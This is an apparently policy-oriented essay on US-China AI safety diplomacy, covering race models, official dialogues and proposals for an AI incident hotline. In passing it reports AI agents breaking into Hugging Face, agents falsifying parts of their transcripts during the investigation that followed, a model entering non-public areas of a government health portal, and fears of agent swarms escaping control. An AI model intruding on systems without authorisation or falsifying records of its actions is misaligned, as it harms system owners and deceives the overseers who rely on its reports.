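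When every team's capability is public, the leader can see how close the race is and sets its safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is only 0.2, and the probability of disaster is 80%. If the leader took more care, the runner-up would benefit from cutting its own safety to overtake.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that everyone is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. This is hard to apply now. In 2013 researchers might plausibly not have known even their own capabilities, because nobody knew which methods would lead to powerful AI. Companies now test their models constantly, so the practical choice is whether to keep the results private. In the table, privacy doesn't change the risk at enmity 1 and raises it at 0.5. Privacy lowers the risk when skill matters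 more than cutting corners. If the maximum capability is 2, for example, the risk at enmity 1 is 33% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when all capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can obstruct the trust that an agreement needs.

The model assumes that one winner takes everything, but American and Chinese companies keep releasing AI systems within months of one another. Still, it gives diplomats a reason to talk about precautions before they compare capabilities. Precautions and capabilities are hard to separate completely, since testing whether an AI system can design a pathogen also reveals its capabilities in biology.

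### What cooperation can give away

Cooperation can also reduce a state's lead. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes the ways this can happen.

Some safety methods also make AI more capable wherever they are used. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, can make the model both safer and better at its tasks. Other exchanges may help a weaker rival catch up. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, so testers who share their techniques for drawing out a model's full ability may be sharing a way to improve it. Joint work can also expose secrets that have little to do with AI. Researchers estimating how much damage AI hackers could do to a country's digital infrastructure may need to know where that infrastructure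 is weak. A partner could also hide a backdoor, or secret means of access, in software that both sides use.

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of work with these risks in mind, and judge verification research and the writing of shared protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure or the testing of models. Verification research does little to improve AI because it mostly develops ways to check claims, such as how much compute a company used to train a model. But inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a state could plant a flaw in the verification tools that let it fake compliance. Developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to look for flaws would make such a trick harder to hide.

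Protocols are written procedures or standards, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what both sides already know, so there is little to leak, although states try to shape international standards in their own favour. Shared infrastructure is riskier because computers for safety research can also train dangerous systems. The risk of cooperating on testing depends on what is tested. Rivals could compare ways of measuring false or biased answers without revealing much, but tests of hacking ability are much more sensitive.

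These are expert judgements rather than measurements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not compare the benefits of each area. That omission matters because neither side learns much from writing down what both already know, which is largely why protocols are both safe and limited. The United States could explain its nuclear locks to the Soviet Union because they were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. Tests for dangerous AI abilities are often harder to separate from the abilities themselves.

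### American doubts about Beijing

A state can use talks to gain time. In the pure race, it does best if it persuades its rival to be careful and then rushes ahead itself. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Harding (2026) urges American officials to doubt that guardrails without enforcement or verification would constrain China. He wants them to judge a summit by what China does afterwards, and not to trade a lasting advantage for a temporary diplomatic gain. He thinks a stable relationship would mainly serve Beijing if it restrained American responses while Chinese pressure continued.

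Part of Harding's evidence is that China promised in May 2026 to buy American farm goods, but its soybean purchases had only recently picked up when he was writing in September. This is a fair reason to check China's promises, but it is a weaker guide to AI safety, because China buys soybeans partly to satisfy Washington and has its own reasons to stop its models from escaping control. Beijing also gains little by stalling while Trump refuses to slow down, though it would gain much more if Washington relaxed its chip controls to keep the talks going.

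Harding also mentions reports that a Chinese order for Boeing aircraft was in trouble because Beijing feared relying on support that the United States could later restrict. Both governments worry about agreements that leave them exposed.

### Safety as a pretext for containment

Beijing fears that Washington will use AI safety to hold China back. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, in The Korea Times, reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned before the official AI dialogue opened that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. American export controls add to that fear. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control and, in the same remarks, opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

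After Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September for slower AI development, China's state-run Global Times described his plan as an attempt "to curb China's AI development", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said that China would never let any country dominate AI.

China's record on AI risks is mixed, which makes this suspicion harder to dismiss than if China ignored them. Monthly output of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI cited by The Korea Times. But only five of China's ten leading model developers reported the results of any safety evaluation alongside a release in the past year.

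The payoff tables above leave out the containment problem because they treat the two states as equals. A joint slowdown might preserve an American lead, so China might value it at 2 instead of 3. China would then rush even in the shared-danger table, because rushing would get it 2.5 instead of 2 if the United States were careful and 2 instead of 1 if the United States rushed. Proof that the United States was being careful would not change this, because China would want to know how the slowdown affected the gap between them.

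### A slower pace and an American lead

Amodei (2026) wants to reduce the danger from AI and keep the lead in developing it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gives two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed what a misaligned group of agents might do. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

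Amodei proposes three steps. Each frontier company would give independent evaluators access like an employee's to check its safety practices. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult. Lastly, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

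Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, because a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" (Bauschard 2026, *The Race to What?*). If their lead is really two to three months, they can delay by only that long, far short of a year or two. A longer delay would therefore require either a wider lead or Chinese restraint. To protect the lead, Amodei supports limits on chip sales to China and measures against model theft and unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. These measures would also hold back his company's Chinese competitors, and Beijing calls such measures containment.

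The Armstrong model with public capabilities gives his position theoretical support. In it, the leader takes more care as its lead grows, so a larger American lead would make the American system safer. Anthropic has argued that democracies mainly need to avoid squandering their lead in compute. But the runner-up in the Armstrong model can respond only by cutting safety, while a real state has other options. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

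Bauschard also asks what a lead means, since one country could have the best model while the other had more robots, more factories or better cyber defences. This is a good question, because nobody can slow down by the size of a lead without first agreeing how to measure it. He sees a contradiction in warning that AI might escape human control and then assuming, when the subject is China, that it will obey whichever government owns it. This overstates the inconsistency, since Amodei warns that Chinese projects would risk losing control too.

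Amodei's language could make the third step harder. In a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it authoritarian and a grave danger. He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but acknowledges that it did not examine political leaders. The Toda Peace Institute objects more fundamentally to building AI governance around a coalition of democracies. The risks extend beyond the coalition's borders, and a scheme that excludes much of the world would lack the legitimacy and means of verification it needs.

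### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan's proposal for "AI safety in parallel" avoids much of this difficulty because it requires less than Amodei's plan, which eventually needs rivals to coordinate. In the payoff tables, Sheehan's approach works if the danger at home is great enough that a country does better by being careful even when its rival rushes. Talks then help both sides improve at what they already want to do.

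The United States and China could share warnings about new threats and methods for finding dangerous abilities. If technical detail revealed too much, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead. Sheehan thinks the United States can also learn from China, which over four years has built a system of mandatory registration and testing for AI models. Experts from companies, universities and government write the standards together. He wants the United States to study how the system works in practice, without copying Chinese controls on speech.

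Sheehan replies to the sceptics that talks can be informative without trust. American officials can learn how well their counterparts understand a risk. Combined with their own analysis of China's interests, this could raise or lower their estimate of the chance that China will be careful, which is what matters in the shared-danger table. The evidence is imperfect, since Chinese officials may understand a risk without acting on it.

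Sheehan rules out using safety talks with China to bargain. If China offers safety measures only in return for looser chip controls, he would walk away, because he thinks governments do safety work badly when they do it as a favour to another country. This protects the talks from one kind of stalling and from the suspicion that safety can be traded for concessions. It does not remove China's fear of containment, because the chip controls would stay in place. Sheehan is relying on Beijing to see enough danger at home to take part anyway.

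Sheehan's approach has little to offer if leaders believe that they are in a pure race. He admits that, depending on how the technology develops, it "might well prove insufficient", and writes that governments would then have to adapt quickly. That may be difficult, because even the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year, and the danger that Amodei describes could arrive in less.

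## Official talks between the United States and China

The United States and China could respond faster to a new danger if their officials are already talking. The two governments have confirmed only two rounds of official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024 and in New York in September 2026. A third was due on 27 November 2026, but by 5 December neither government appeared to have said whether it took place.

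### How an official dialogue works

An official dialogue usually starts with a mandate, in which the two leaders instruct their governments to discuss a subject. Officials need one because talking to a rival is politically risky at home, and a public instruction from the president protects them. Each government then chooses a lead agency, which affects what the talks cover. Arms control specialists look for limits and ways to check them, while a finance ministry is used to bargaining over trade.

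The lead agencies settle the agenda, participants and date. At the meeting, each delegation sets out its government's position. Each government then publishes a readout, its own summary of what happened. Neither needs the other's approval for the text, so differences between the readouts often show what one government wanted on the record and the other did not. If the leaders want results, the agencies set up working groups, small teams that meet between the main rounds to deal with one topic and report back.

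Recent trade talks took about six months to get from the leaders' agreement to specialists discussing details. Trump and Xi agreed at their May 2026 summit to set up a Board of Trade, which began operating in late September. Its agriculture working group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss product rules and market access, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). The AI dialogue received its mandate at the same summit, but neither government appears to have announced a working group for it.

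### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva the following May. The White House's senior director for technology and national security and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American delegation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The foreign ministry department that handles North America led the Chinese delegation. None of the delegation leaders came from a body that tests AI models.

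The two sides gave different accounts of their talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the United States raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while China objected strongly to American restrictions on its AI sector, such as limits on chip exports. An earlier Geopolitechs post, *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, found very limited consensus and no agreement in the Chinese readout.

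Six months after the Geneva talks, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. They had been negotiating since before the Geneva talks over a single sentence that both presidents could endorse.

The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still analyse radar data, warn of an attack or recommend targets, and a president might have only minutes to question the result. The two governments also did not agree on any way to check each other's compliance. But a government that handed the decision to a machine would contradict its own published statement. In mid-2026 the Asia Society still called the Lima statement the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

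### The lapse and the return to talks

Neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department envoy's post survived the change of American president in January 2025. The Asia Society mainly blames staffing, because diplomats and White House generalists ran the channel without an institution that both understood frontier models and had authority over them. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because technical staff are also vulnerable to politics. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns, the head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. An administration that wanted to drop the Geneva talks could have done so regardless of who ran them.

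In April 2026 Anthropic gave a limited group access to Mythos, a new AI model whose hacking abilities alarmed both governments and helped bring them back to talks. Lizzi Lee, a specialist on the Chinese economy, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Chinese officials first treated Mythos as American hype or a pretext for denying China access. They then began to worry that American companies would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecoms networks and logistics systems remained exposed. This gave Beijing its own reason to discuss cyberattacks and crisis communication.

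Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that they had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had already said much the same, but the Asia Society noted that Washington had issued no matching statement, and saw this as an early sign that the two governments were not equally prepared.

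### New York and Washington, September 2026

The first round under Trump took place in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead those negotiations, chaired it, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. China's foreign ministry had described the Geneva talks as the first dialogue between the two governments. Different Chinese ministries ran the two dialogues.

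One advantage of attaching AI to the trade talks is that Bessent and He have their leaders' confidence and meet often; their governments held the eighth round of talks in September. But the two men also bargain over tariffs and chips, which makes it easier for either side to demand a trade concession in return for progress on safety.

On 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments published what their leaders had agreed. The Chinese foreign ministry listed a communication channel for AI incidents and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described similar outcomes but used "SI" ("super intelligence") instead of "AI", and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. Chinese statements kept using "AI".

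The term "SI" may only reflect Trump's taste, but it could cause trouble in a more detailed agreement. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than any human. An American text about "SI incidents" could therefore be read as covering every faulty AI agent, as the White House presumably intends, or almost no existing system.

The summit also led to a plan to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between the two armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the new working-level contacts as an effort to make stability depend less on the two presidents' relationship.

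### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen understanding

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides would meet in Shenzhen to advance the dialogue, and he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" but warned against illusions about their differences. ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026) reported that China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner and called in general terms for cooperation and careful management of disagreements.

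Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that this agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes Xi's call for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions.

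The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Bessent probably did not invent it, since his account fits Xi's general remarks about human control. But the Chinese government has not publicly committed to the military part, and could later say that Xi meant something else.

The wording also leaves a lot open. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. They would have to decide which actions count as major and what counts as human involvement, since an officer with ten seconds to approve a computer's list of targets is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime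 pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He said China's armed forces want AI precisely so that they can act faster than their adversaries.

### The November round

UDN reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the next AI dialogue and that their teams were settling its agenda and participants, partly online. In a Caixin commentary on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri still described the dialogue as due that month and proposed that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

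On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The next day, China's Commerce Ministry asked the United States to return to dialogue and reserved the right to retaliate. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

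The AI round may have gone ahead quietly, one side may have postponed it, or officials may have treated their contacts in Shenzhen as the promised November exchange. To Thema's *Συνάντηση Τραμπ*, a Greek report that draws on Reuters, cites three people familiar with the preparations who had said that the two sides planned further AI discussions alongside the summit there. None of these explanations has clear support, and there is no public result. The two presidents can next discuss the matter in person at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

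### Expertise without authority

Bessent proposed that testing specialists compare methods, which would require each government to send people who know how to test a model and can speak for their government. The Asia Society argues that neither government has a body with both the expertise and the authority. It calls this the expertise-authority gap. The agencies that know most about testing frontier models often have little power, and the powerful ones often cannot judge the models.

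| Body | What it brings | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department | The largest pool of model-testing expertise in the US government, and voluntary testing agreements with five leading companies | Any power to license a model or stop its release |
| US National Security Agency | Knowledge of hacking, and great influence in Washington | A plausible role in early talks, as an intelligence agency that spies on China |
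| US Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordination of cyber policy, and a large part in drafting the June 2026 order on AI | A remit that reaches beyond cybersecurity |
| US National Nuclear Security Administration | Classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since April 2024 | A general role in judging frontier models |
| US Treasury | Leadership of the talks and access to the president | Experience of AI policy, and enough staff |
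| China's foreign ministry | Experience of AI diplomacy | Its own capacity to test models |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Power over AI services offered to the Chinese public | A clear mandate to judge frontier risks |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Links among Chinese technical experts | Authority over companies |

The Asia Society also lists China's ministries for industry, science, state security and public security, its planning commission and its armed forces as having a stake. It concludes that Beijing has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier risks. Some Chinese officials have relevant experience. Sun Xiaobo, then head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, co-chaired an AI dialogue with Britain in May 2025, and officials from four other Chinese agencies took part, according to the ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial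 Intelligence* (2025). Sun has since become the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, but China's dialogue with the United States runs through He Lifeng and the trade negotiators.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that partly addresses the American side of the problem. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. National security agencies, working with CAISI, then measure the models' hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. The scheme is voluntary and deals mainly with cyber risks. Classifying the benchmark makes sense, since a published threshold could reveal what American hackers can do, but it also means that American officials could not show the test to their Chinese counterparts.

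The Asia Society thinks any serious discussion of testing must include CAISI, but CAISI is in an awkward position. It has published unflattering assessments of Chinese models, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations while the government put the order into effect. The nuclear specialists may be easier to involve, because they already run classified tests and neither government wants a terrorist group to get help with a weapon.

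The September talks went ahead despite the gap, since Bessent and He needed only their leaders' backing to start. The gap becomes a serious obstacle when the talks turn to detail. Trade negotiators can agree that both sides should test models for biological risks, but they cannot tell whether the other side's tests are any good.

### What former negotiators expect

Officials could start with the topics on which talks are most likely to make progress. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who did this research at GovAI, an AI policy research centre, published a poll on the question in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026. He surveyed two groups of experts: people who had taken part in official US-China dialogues under Barack Obama, Trump and Biden, and people involved in unofficial US-China talks on AI safety. They rated twelve possible topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility, meaning the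 chance that a government dialogue could make meaningful progress, and for value in reducing serious risks from advanced AI.

Former negotiators and participants in unofficial talks both thought cooperation valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would work. The former negotiators thought productive dialogue was more likely than not on only two topics: nuclear risk, which the Lima statement already addresses, and the use of new AI models to find and fix weaknesses in open-source software, the freely available code on which both countries' computer systems rely. The participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the issues more urgent.

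When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics did best:

- limiting the help that AI models could give with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- controls on models to protect biosecurity
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

He suggests starting with a working group on the first three, because specialists can discuss them in technical terms and the two governments' interests mostly align.

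The former negotiators' pessimism deserves some weight, since they have watched official talks fail. People in unofficial talks mostly meet Chinese counterparts who want to cooperate but cannot commit their government, so their optimism may not carry over to official talks. But the negotiators' experience comes largely from before either government had to worry about an AI hacking tool like Mythos. Kimmel does not say how many people he asked, and he does not appear to have polled Chinese officials. The poll is best read as informed opinion about which topics to raise first, and its percentages should not carry much weight.

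The choice of software weaknesses is a little surprising, since cyber operations are among the most contentious subjects between the two countries. The Asia Society considers them particularly sensitive because of Chinese intrusions into American infrastructure. Repairing a flaw in shared code protects everyone who uses it, which may explain the score. But an unrepaired flaw is useful to a spy agency, and each side would wonder which flaws the other was withholding. Kimmel suggests that a statement of principles could help, though he warns that the work needs close cooperation.

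### How earlier talks failed

Kimmel also describes how earlier dialogues broke down. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues. It also suspended talks on climate change, although the issue was unrelated to Taiwan and both countries had an interest in dealing with it. A shared interest in AI safety may therefore give the AI dialogue little protection in a similar crisis. Relations also suffered badly after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001.

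A dispute over Taiwan could also stop a dialogue on AI. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States should do the right thing on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. China tends to suspend military contacts first in a military crisis, so assigning the AI dialogue to trade negotiators might protect it, but this would also expose it to disputes over tariffs.

When Xi visited Obama in 2015, the two governments pledged not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets through hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

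Suppose that hackers linked to an army steal the design of a jet engine and their government denies any part in it. If investigators prove the link, the government can reply that it wanted the design for defence, which the pledge allowed. If a commercial manufacturer later builds a similar engine, the victim still has to show that the theft was meant for commercial use from the start. The accused government holds the evidence on every point. A promise that AI will not act alone in "major" military actions has a similar weakness, because the government that launched an attack would know best how much of it a computer had decided and whether the action counted as major.

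### Are talks without commitments worth holding?

Besides the worry that Beijing could use talks to gain time, Kimmel acknowledges that both governments can present themselves as responsible without changing anything. He adds that the two sides may use the same words differently. Xi's call for "secure and controllable" AI may refer to AI that protects its users, or to AI that keeps Chinese technology free of foreign interference.

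Some former American officials agree with Sheehan that talks are useful for what they reveal. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said at an Asia Society event that dialogue is how Americans "get visibility into where China is going" with AI. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that Chu thinks Washington should treat dialogue as self-preservation.

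How much that is worth depends on how easily the other side can bluff. Suppose that, with the shared-danger payoffs, Washington is 60% sure that Beijing will be careful. This is below the two-thirds threshold, so Washington rushes, for an average payoff of 2.3. Now suppose that talks would leave a good impression 90% of the time if Beijing meant to be careful and 50% of the time if it meant to rush. A good impression would raise Washington's estimate to 73%, enough to make being careful the better choice, and a bad one would lower it to 23%. Washington's average payoff would rise only slightly, to 2.37, compared with 2.6 if it knew Beijing's intentions for certain.

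If a government that meant to rush could make a good impression seven times out of ten, the talks would be worthless to Washington. Even after a good impression, Washington would put the chance that Beijing did not mean to rush at only about 66%. That is just short of the two thirds Washington would need to hold back, so it would rush whatever it heard. The talks could be more valuable if they also changed Beijing's plans, which this calculation leaves out.

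Who attends the talks matters a great deal. A trade negotiator can read out a reassuring statement whatever his government intends, but it is harder to bluff through a day of questions from professional model testers about which dangers their counterparts look for and what they do when they find one. Kimmel also wants Washington to ask companies, academics and safety organisations in advance what the talks should cover, as it did before setting up the Board of Trade. That would be an easy way to bring in expertise that neither government has enough of.

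Non-binding talks are worth holding as long as they require little sacrifice, and so far Washington has given up little for them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. Xi still met Trump and repeated his call for the two countries to work together on the risks of AI.

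## Channels for warning of AI incidents

Talks held every few months are of little use in an emergency. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on an incident channel meant for such cases, but by 5 December neither government had published a description of how it would work.

### From detection to follow-up

Suppose an AI agent belonging to an American company gets into the network of a Chinese power company. A company will usually be the first to notice, so governments depend on companies to tell them before they can warn each other. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and that bills to require it have stalled in Congress. They add that Chinese companies do not currently supply the information a channel would need either.

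An official then has to decide whether the event is serious enough to pass on. Without a written threshold, a duty officer will probably delay the warning to consult a superior, who will consult a lawyer.

The warning also has to reach someone with both the expertise to understand it and the authority to act on it, and few people in either government have both.

Whoever receives the warning must know it is genuine, particularly now that AI can imitate voices. The two governments could agree in advance on named contacts, codes and a second line for calling back. Written messages help too. The line Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 carried text, which gave translators time to work and left a record.

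The message needs enough detail for the other side to rule out an attack: when the intrusion began, who was running the agent, which systems it reached and whether anyone has stopped it. It does not need to explain how the model works.

The two sides later have to correct their first account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. They published their findings more than six weeks after the attack ended, and their data still lacked a small fraction of the agents' activity. Agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that the researchers evaluated. An official who passed on the company's first account in good faith could also have passed on the agents' falsehoods.

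### The lines that already exist

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington relied on a messenger to carry its telegrams to the Western Union office. The ambassador later recalled praying that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) uses the story to explain why the two superpowers set up their hotline the following year.

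Washington and Beijing have two publicly known hotlines, the Beijing-Washington hotline, which dates from 1998, and the Defense Telephone Link between their armed forces, which dates from 2008. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Karson and Koh) finds both poorly suited to AI because neither has specialists who could judge what an incident means, and the two governments have no agreed definitions or procedures. The defence link also requires 48 hours' notice for a call. OpenAI's agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face's systems within 13 hours, according to *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone). A call requested at the start of those 13 hours would have begun about 35 hours after they ended.

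The defence link has helped at least once. In 2020 American officials learned that Chinese commanders feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the link to reassure them.

The hotline between the American and Chinese defence chiefs did not help in the balloon crisis of 2023. On 4 February, an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon off South Carolina after it had drifted across the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon, while Beijing said it was a civilian research airship that had blown off course. The Pentagon said that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin requested a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, immediately after the shootdown, and that the Chinese side declined. China's defence ministry said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

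The equipment was working. Chinese officials had also left calls on the leaders' hotline unanswered after the 1999 embassy bombing in Belgrade and the 2001 aircraft collision, according to Karson and Koh. In 2020, Chinese commanders were frightened and wanted information. In 2023, the Americans wanted to explain something they had already done, and refusing to talk was a form of protest. These few cases suggest that Beijing is more likely to answer when it wants information.

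Chinese officers have also long objected to military hotlines, which they compare to seatbelts for speeders, arguing that the lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to take risks near China. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes American announcements of new military channels as a ritual that is unlikely to have much practical effect. The objection makes some sense for naval patrols and perhaps for military drones, but less for a company that has lost control of its software, because no government causes that kind of accident to test another's resolve.

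### Competing designs

In 2024, Ruhl proposed a line covering both civilian and military AI, either as a new channel or through an explicit agreement to discuss AI on the existing ones. One of his models was a 1971 agreement in which Washington and Moscow promised to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons and to warn of planned missile launches. He suggested that an AI version could include notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. This was ambitious even then, and it has since become harder. Ruhl pointed out that American companies already had to report such training runs to their own government, but in January 2025 Donald Trump revoked the Biden order that required this.

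Karson and Koh, writing after the May 2026 summit in Beijing, propose a much more limited channel. It would be voluntary and carry only technical facts about incidents, with no duty to act on them. The State Department would run the American side with CAISI, the government's model-testing centre. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI services. Regular non-emergency messages would keep the channel in use. Karson and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are the most likely to stop during a political dispute.

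They would also send clearly adversarial incidents, where one state has identified the other as the attacker, to other mechanisms. In principle this keeps accusations off the line. But in the first hours of a break-in nobody knows whether it is an attack, and a government that suspects an attack has the most urgent need to ask the other state about it.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai wants a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents because he worries that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The hotline might be included in the crisis-prevention memorandum that the US and Chinese armed forces plan to sign, though the record of 2023 is a drawback.

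Civilians and military officers could run a channel together. Karson and Koh note that a State Department official heads the American centre for exchanging nuclear notifications, with a serving officer as deputy. They suggest that an AI version could have a deputy from CAISI instead. Keeping a military deputy as well would be sensible, because the armed forces will be preparing a response while civilians are still gathering information.

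In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose building the channel into a standing dialogue, modelled on the meetings at which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. Its members would write shared definitions, exchange information, set up notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. This would take longer than connecting two offices, but the two countries need some way to agree on definitions.

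### What the September agreement leaves open

Bessent has described the channel as a direct way for either government to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements do not specify what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the line or what should happen after an alert. Neither government clarified these points after the Shenzhen summit.

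The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* points out that the 1963 hotline worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like. AI incidents are much more varied. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

Two analysts suggested different triggers for using the channel in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Karson and Koh define an incident as a sudden event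 that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response.

These definitions lead to different answers in practice. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The table applies the definitions to an intrusion like this one, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, and Chan's hospital case, assuming that each crossed between the United States and China.

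| Trigger | Statistics portal | Software platform | Hospital shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorised access by an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Karson and Koh: danger needing a large-scale response | No | Doubtful | Yes |

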